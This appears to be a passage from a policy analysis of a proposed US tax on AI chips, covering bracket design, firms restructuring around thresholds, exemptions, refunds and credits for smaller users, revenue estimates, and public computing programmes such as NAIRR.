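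*New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson for the Tax Foundation, objects that the white paper never defines a small local operator, so a company deciding whether to build cannot tell whether it would be exempt. They calculate that a 4 per cent tax on sales could take 40 per cent or even 200 per cent of a company's net income, which implies profit margins of 10 and 2 per cent. They also worry that the financing rules could cover too many companies and that investment would move abroad. The white paper has not settled how to treat foreign data centres.

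A chip tax with brackets would avoid the disputes about receipts, because the government would count chips instead. But a company would still owe the tax even if its chips never made money.

### Firms that reorganise around a limit

Faivre and Cen see an advantage in taxes because governments can aim them at large actors, for example with rates that rise in steps or a threshold below which nobody pays. But they think thresholds based on a model's training compute or number of parameters are "brittle", because firms will restructure to stay just below them. A firm might relabel a system or make minor design changes while keeping most of what the system does. These thresholds also go out of date quickly.

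A developer can avoid a limit on training compute by training a model with slightly less, but it cannot easily hide 100,000 chips. It can, however, arrange for someone else to own them, so the effectiveness of a limit on chip purchases depends largely on the rules about affiliates and renting.

Brackets give companies less reason to restructure than notches do. At the 1,000-chip limit in the bracket schedule, the next chip costs $4,000 more, whereas crossing the notch at 10,000 chips costs $100 million. But under brackets, each extra affiliate would still save a company $804 million a year, enough to cover large legal fees.

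Faivre and Cen point out that firms might respond to an AI tax by breaking up into specialised companies, which is not always bad. If a chip tax led Google to sell its cloud business to independent owners, control of compute would become less concentrated. Setting up new subsidiaries would change Google's tax bill but leave it in control of the same compute.

They also suggest taxing unusually high profits that come from scarcity or market power. This tax would spare most small companies without needing a size threshold, and firms would not have to count chips. But it would also spare a frontier developer that spent more than it earned, as OpenAI did in 2025, no matter how much compute it controlled.

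### Whether large users should pay more per chip

A rising rate makes sense for some purposes and not for others. The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 for taxing activities that harm other people, and the standard rule is that the tax should equal the harm done by one more unit. Let Bᵢ(qᵢ) be the benefit that user i gets from qᵢ chips, p the price of a chip, and h the harm that each chip does to others. The benefit to society after all costs is

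Σ [Bᵢ(qᵢ) − p qᵢ − h qᵢ]

This is largest when every user's last chip is worth p + h. A user taxed tᵢ per chip buys until the last chip is worth p + tᵢ, so the best tax is h for every user, whatever their size.

Taxing large users at a higher rate would leave some chips with users who get less value from them. Suppose a chip costs $40,000, a small user pays no tax and a large user pays 30 per cent. The small user buys chips until the last one is worth $40,000 to it, while the large user stops when the last one is worth $52,000. Moving one chip from the small user to the large one would create about $12,000 more value and do the same harm. A government that wanted to help small users would do better to tax everyone at the same rate and give small users a payment that did not depend on how many chips they bought.

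Pollution from electricity roughly fits this case, since a kilowatt-hour does the same damage whether a university or Google uses it. The damage varies by location, though, and Faivre and Cen regard a uniform rate as a possible second-best answer when the government cannot measure those differences.

The best tax rate rises with the size of the user if an extra chip does more harm when a larger user has it. Suppose the harm from a user with q chips is cq², where c is a constant. One more chip then adds harm of about 2cq, so the best tax per chip is proportional to the number of chips the user has. If the best rate is 30 per cent of the price for a user with a million chips, it is 3 per cent for a user with 100,000 and 0.3 per cent for one with 10,000. The 10 per cent middle rate in the bracket schedule would then be too high for everyone who paid it, and the top rate would be too low for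 anyone with more than a million chips.

If some fears about frontier AI are right, harm does grow in this way. The largest training runs may produce the most dangerous systems, and a company that already controls much of the world's compute may gain more power from another 100,000 chips than a newcomer would. Faivre and Cen call the expected harm from such catastrophic risks inherently speculative, so it isn't possible to tell from the evidence how steeply the rate should rise.

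The number of chips a company buys is also a poor measure of risk, because Google and Meta use many of theirs for purposes other than frontier AI. A developer that puts 100,000 chips into one training run may pose more risk than a cloud provider that rents a million to thousands of customers. Taxing final users on their total compute would match the risk better. Taxing each training run by its size would match it better still, but developers could keep their runs just below each threshold.

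Fairness is a weaker argument for rising rates on chips than on income. People with high incomes pay higher rates partly because an extra dollar matters less to them, but the cost of taxing a company falls on its owners, staff and customers. A startup owned by a few rich investors could pay a lower rate than a large company owned by millions of pension savers.

Small users have trouble borrowing, which is a better argument for graduated rates. A laboratory with a fixed grant might get $80,000 worth of research from one more chip but be unable to pay $50,000 for it. A flat tax would then take chips away from work worth more than their full cost, including the harm. A lower rate for small users would prevent some of this loss. A larger grant would too, and would also help laboratories that rent their chips from a giant cloud provider.

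## Exemptions, refunds and public computing paid for by the tax

A government can keep a single tax rate and still protect smaller users. It can exempt them when they buy chips, refund the tax to whoever uses the chips, or spend part of the revenue on free computing for them. Universities mostly own their chips, startups mostly rent theirs, and some research groups have no compute budget, so no single method would help everybody.

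### Exempting schools at purchase

US law has long exempted schools from federal taxes on manufactured goods. The Congressional Research Service (1998) lists five general exemptions: a manufacturer owes no tax when it first sells an article for further manufacture, for export, as supplies for ships and aircraft, to a state or local government, or to a nonprofit educational organisation for its exclusive use. The exemption for further manufacture would suit a chip tax well because it would prevent the same chip from being taxed twice. Nvidia could sell a chip untaxed to a server maker, which would owe the tax when it sold the server.

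Public universities would probably qualify for an exemption as part of a state government, and private ones as educational organisations. But an educational organisation normally needs a regular faculty, a curriculum and enrolled students, so a nonprofit safety laboratory without students would pay the full tax on chips that a university could buy untaxed for the same experiment. Congress could exempt all research nonprofits, but OpenAI began as one, so the law would also need a limit on size or commercial use. Federal agencies pay most excise taxes unless a statute exempts them, so a national laboratory could owe the tax too.

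The government checks eligibility mainly through paperwork. The seller and the school must both register with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and the buyer certifies what the goods are for. A seller who accepts that certificate in good faith doesn't owe the tax even if the buyer lied, and this rule covers sales to schools, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile, a customs reference site.

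Honest sellers are therefore safe, but a dishonest buyer has a lot to gain. With a 25 per cent tax, a chip costs an exempt university $40,000 and a company $50,000. If the university resells it to the company for $45,000, each gains $5,000, or $5 million on a thousand chips. Diesel has the same problem, because farmers can buy it untaxed and truckers can't. Untaxed diesel contains a red dye, so inspectors can detect it in a truck's tank, and the penalty is $10 a gallon or $1,000, whichever is greater. Serial numbers could identify untaxed chips in the same way. The university would owe the tax if one of its chips turned up with another owner within, say, four years.

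Lending out chips is harder to detect than selling them, because the chips never move. Suppose a university buys 500 chips and saves $5 million in tax, and a company pays for a "joint research centre" that gets 60 per cent of the computing time. A strict exclusive-use rule would forbid this, but it could also forbid ordinary cooperation with industry. More than 2,000 students a year do research at centres that NSF supports jointly with companies, according to NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026). A better rule would make the university repay the tax on the company's share of the time, or $3 million. That share could be calculated from the records cluster software already keeps of who runs which job.

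The tax could also exempt a small number of chips for every buyer, whatever their use. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends excluding small-scale computing from compute-based controls, partly to protect privacy. A ten-chip allowance would follow that advice, but like size brackets, it would give large companies a reason to split up their purchases.

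An exemption at purchase doesn't help a university or startup that rents, because the buyer is a cloud provider that does not qualify.

### Refunding the final user

Exempt users of fuel often pay the tax when they buy it and claim the money back afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Excise Taxes and Statutory Exemptions* lists farming, state and local government, and nonprofit education among the exempt uses. A business with an exempt use can generally file for a refund once it is owed $750, and otherwise waits for its annual tax return. The refund is easy to calculate because the tax is a fixed amount per gallon.

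Someone who rents a chip can't see how much tax is in the rent, so the government would have to set a standard refund per hour, such as the 36 cents in the earlier example, which assumed 28,000 rented hours per chip. A laboratory that rented 25,000 hours would send in its invoices and get $9,000. The cloud provider would also have to confirm that it had paid tax on those chips, because chips that predate the tax weren't taxed. IRS's *Publication 510 (12/2025), Excise Taxes* (2025) allows only one credit for each amount of fuel. Chip-hours would need the same rule, or the provider and its customer could both claim a refund for the same hours.

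A standard refund would often be the wrong amount. In a shortage like the one in 2026, the tax would hardly raise rents, so the $9,000 would be a windfall. The refund would be too small if a provider passed on the whole tax but rented its chips out for fewer hours than the government assumed. Startups that buy access to a model would have no hours to claim for unless the developer reported how much computing each customer used.

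Refunds also work when a middleman handles the sale. In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 63-86* (1963), a cooperative bought taxed goods and resold them to schools. The cooperative was not an educational organisation, so the manufacturer could not sell to it tax-free. But the manufacturer could reclaim the tax on goods the cooperative resold to qualifying schools. A chip tax could treat sales through dealers the same way, though the January tariff does not.

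The main drawback of refunds is that users have to pay the tax first. Suppose a laboratory has $400,000 and chips cost $50,000 each, including $10,000 in tax. It buys eight chips and later gets $80,000 back. After it buys a ninth and receives the refund on that one, it has $40,000 left. That would cover a tenth chip without the tax, but the laboratory needs $50,000 up front, so it ends up with nine chips instead of ten. It may not even get the ninth if its grant ends before the first refund arrives.

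A company could route its work through a university's cloud account and split the refund. At 36 cents per chip-hour, this would pay only on a large scale. A claim for a million chip-hours would bring in $360,000, but that is equivalent to running 114 chips all year. Most academic projects use eight or fewer, so an auditor would notice.

### Fixed credits and free carbon allowances

Exemptions and full refunds both remove the tax's incentive to economise, because another chip still costs the user $40,000. A fixed credit keeps that incentive. If the government instead pays the laboratory $100,000 in cash, whatever it buys, the laboratory has $500,000. That is enough for ten chips at $50,000 each, but the laboratory saves $50,000 for each chip it does not buy.

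| Policy | Chips the laboratory can buy | Saving from buying one fewer |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10 | $40,000 |
| Flat tax without relief | 8 | $50,000 |
| Exemption at purchase | 10 | $40,000 |
| Refund of the tax paid | 9 | $40,000 |
| Fixed cash credit of $100,000 | 10 | $50,000 |

If the laboratory values the tenth chip at $45,000, it buys the chip under an exemption. With the credit, it instead spends the $50,000 on something more useful, perhaps a programmer who can make the other nine chips do more. The laboratory is no worse off than before the tax, since it could still have bought all ten chips.

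This works only if the credit is payable in cash. If the laboratory could use it only to pay chip tax, its first ten chips would in effect be tax-free, and it would save just $40,000 by giving up one of them.

Carbon markets have used this idea for years. In the European Union's emissions trading system, a factory must hand in an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Many factories get some allowances free, based on their past output and the emissions of the most efficient plants in their industry. If a cement plant gets 100,000 free allowances and emits 90,000 tonnes, it can sell the other 10,000 for €700,000 at €70 each. The plant therefore still has a financial reason to cut emissions, which it would lose if it were exempt.

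Deciding who gets how much is the hard part. If this year's chip purchases raise next year's credit, laboratories have a reason to buy more chips, which undoes part of the tax's effect. A credit based on old purchases avoids this but leaves out newcomers. Paying every laboratory $100,000 treats newcomers fairly, but a university could then relabel one laboratory as three, and some of the money would go to groups that hardly use compute.

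A credit also protects universities' research better than it protects their share of compute. In the earlier table of elasticities, a university group with a general grant and good substitutes for compute cut its use by 27 per cent after a 25 per cent price rise. If a credit fully compensated the group, it would still use about 25 per cent less, because compute would still be expensive compared with its other options. An exemption is therefore better for preserving universities' share of the world's compute, while a credit is better for discouraging the use of chips without harming research.

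### How much the tax would raise

The United States imported $143.2 billion of processing units in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao. A 25 per cent tax on those imports would raise $35.8 billion if volumes stayed the same, and one per cent of that revenue would be $358 million.

That total is probably too high, because the customs category is wider than AI chips and imports would fall. If buyers bore the whole tax and their demand had an elasticity of 1, imports would fall by 20 per cent and the tax would raise $28.6 billion. If chip sellers absorbed most of the tax, as in the straight-line example, revenue would be almost the same, about $28.3 billion, because the tax would apply to a lower price. If AI chips made up only half of the imports, revenue would be about $14 billion, and 1 per cent of it would be about $143 million. Profitable companies would also deduct the chip tax,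 which would cost the Treasury up to 21 cents of corporate tax for every dollar of chip tax. But the import figure leaves out chips made in American factories.

The cost of compensating smaller users depends on how many chips they use. A group with 1 per cent of the taxed chips pays 1 per cent of the tax, so the government could fully repay it with 1 per cent of the revenue, or $358 million if chip sales did not change. A group with 10 per cent of the chips would need $3.6 billion. The cost would be slightly higher if the government also wanted to cover the chips that smaller users had stopped buying.

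The same $358 million could pay a $100,000 credit to each of 3,580 laboratories, or pay to train about 7,000 models, at pre-tax prices, of the size that Tice and colleagues trained for their safety study. Anthropic spent that much on compute every three or four days in the third quarter of 2026.

### Public computing

An exemption or refund does not help a group that buys no compute, such as an academic laboratory with no budget for it. Public computing can help these groups because they can apply for free time on shared machines.

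The American programme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), began as a pilot in January 2024. It was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent, according to Government Executive (2026). It has connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center*). Congress gave the pilot $30 million for the 2026 financial year (Federal Budget IQ, *FY26 Appropriations*). One per cent of six months' revenue from the chip tax would be almost 12 times that amount if volumes did not change, and nearly five times that amount on the lower estimate of $143 million.

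NAIRR provides more than its budget suggests, because some of its private-sector partners, which NSF counts at more than 25, donate computing. Voltage Park promised a million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, according to NSF, which is enough to train 50 of the models in the study by Tice and colleagues. But OpenAI and Microsoft are partners too, so a researcher who wants to test their claims may again depend on their donations. Computing that the government bought with tax revenue would not have this problem.

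NSF is also spending $100 million on regional hubs that will give researchers access to compute and data. NSF put $75 million and Nvidia $77 million into a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build open AI models for science. Open models let many small groups benefit from a single large training run, so the project may do more for them than dividing the same compute into hundreds of small awards.

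Britain's AI Research Resource is much larger, relative to population, than the American pilot. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says the government has committed more than £1 billion to expand it at least twentyfold by 2030 (DSIT, 2026). Spread over five years, that is about £3 a year per person. The American pilot's $30 million is 9 cents per person, and $358 million would be about a dollar. UKRI, the British research funder, also lists up to £250 million for cloud computing under the same programme.

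The American NAIRR mainly serves researchers and educators, while the British resource is also free to small companies and startups. A British startup therefore has less reason than an American one to disguise its work as a professor's research. But a rule based on company size can also give free computing to a startup with rich investors.

Public programmes can check eligibility more closely than a tax office, because applicants have to describe their projects. Reviewers can reject a proposal that looks like product development, and the programme can compare the jobs recipients run with the ones it approved. A professor who also owns a startup could still use the results in its product. Programmes could limit this by requiring recipients to publish their findings, although some safety researchers have good reasons to keep details of a dangerous ability secret.

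Researchers would have more choice with grants than with time on a government machine. They could rent whichever chips suited them or spend part of the money on staff. But the funder would have to check invoices instead of computer logs, and the grants would buy less computing whenever chip rental prices rose.

### Obstacles to spending the money on researchers

The tax could pass without the computing programme it is meant to pay for. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through budget reconciliation. Annual spending bills, however, usually need 60 votes in the Senate. Congress could write permanent funding into the tax bill, but researchers would have to compete for it with everyone else who wants AI revenue. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI Horizon Fund, for example, would spend technology companies' contributions on workers, infrastructure and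 environmental damage.

Promises to fund science have often fallen short. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $17.8 billion for NSF in the 2026 financial year, but Congress provided $8.75 billion. Even money that Congress approves may go unspent. In 2025 President Trump cancelled $234 million for NSF's major research facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

Congress could also use the new money to replace existing spending. NSF requested $655 million for AI in the 2027 financial year, down from $965 million in 2025. A new fund of $358 million would barely cover that $310 million cut. In May a House committee approved a bill that would cut NSF's whole budget by $1.75 billion, according to O'Toole's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*.

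Money in a dedicated fund is harder to divert to other uses. Employers who apply for H-1B work visas pay a fee, and by law part of it goes to NSF scholarships for students in science and technology. NSF expects to spend $113 million on these scholarships in 2027, despite the cuts it proposes elsewhere. A chip tax could fund public computing in the same way, though the fund would shrink whenever chip sales fell.

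Public programmes are also slow. On 2 September 2025, NSF asked for proposals to run NAIRR's operations centre (*Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, NSF, 2025). It announced the winner 364 days later. At its recent pace, the world's AI computing capacity more than triples in that time. But an exemption would take effect on the same day as the tax.

Governments can steer the compute towards research they favour. Bruch reports that the operations centre is aligned with the White House's Genesis Mission, which promotes AI for scientific discovery. Interpretability (the study of how models work internally), security and trust are also among NAIRR's goals, but safety researchers compete for computing time with researchers in every other science. One project described in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* trains a model to identify agricultural pests. A government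 that wanted less scrutiny of its own AI systems could favour projects like that one over safety work without announcing a change of policy. Independent reviewers and a fixed share of compute for safety research would make this harder.

Finally, a budget does not guarantee chips because, as Sastry and colleagues note, their supply increases very little when prices rise. $358 million would have paid for 128 million hours on B200 chips at the 2025 rent of $2.80 an hour, but would pay for only 40 million at the December 2026 rent of $8.92. In a shortage, the programme would also take those hours from other users, including some of the startups it was supposed to help.

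The government could avoid part of this problem by letting cloud providers pay some of the tax in computing time. A fixed number of hours would keep its value to researchers when the price of renting chips rose. But providers would prefer to give time on their oldest chips when demand was lowest, so the law would have to specify which chips counted and when researchers could use them.
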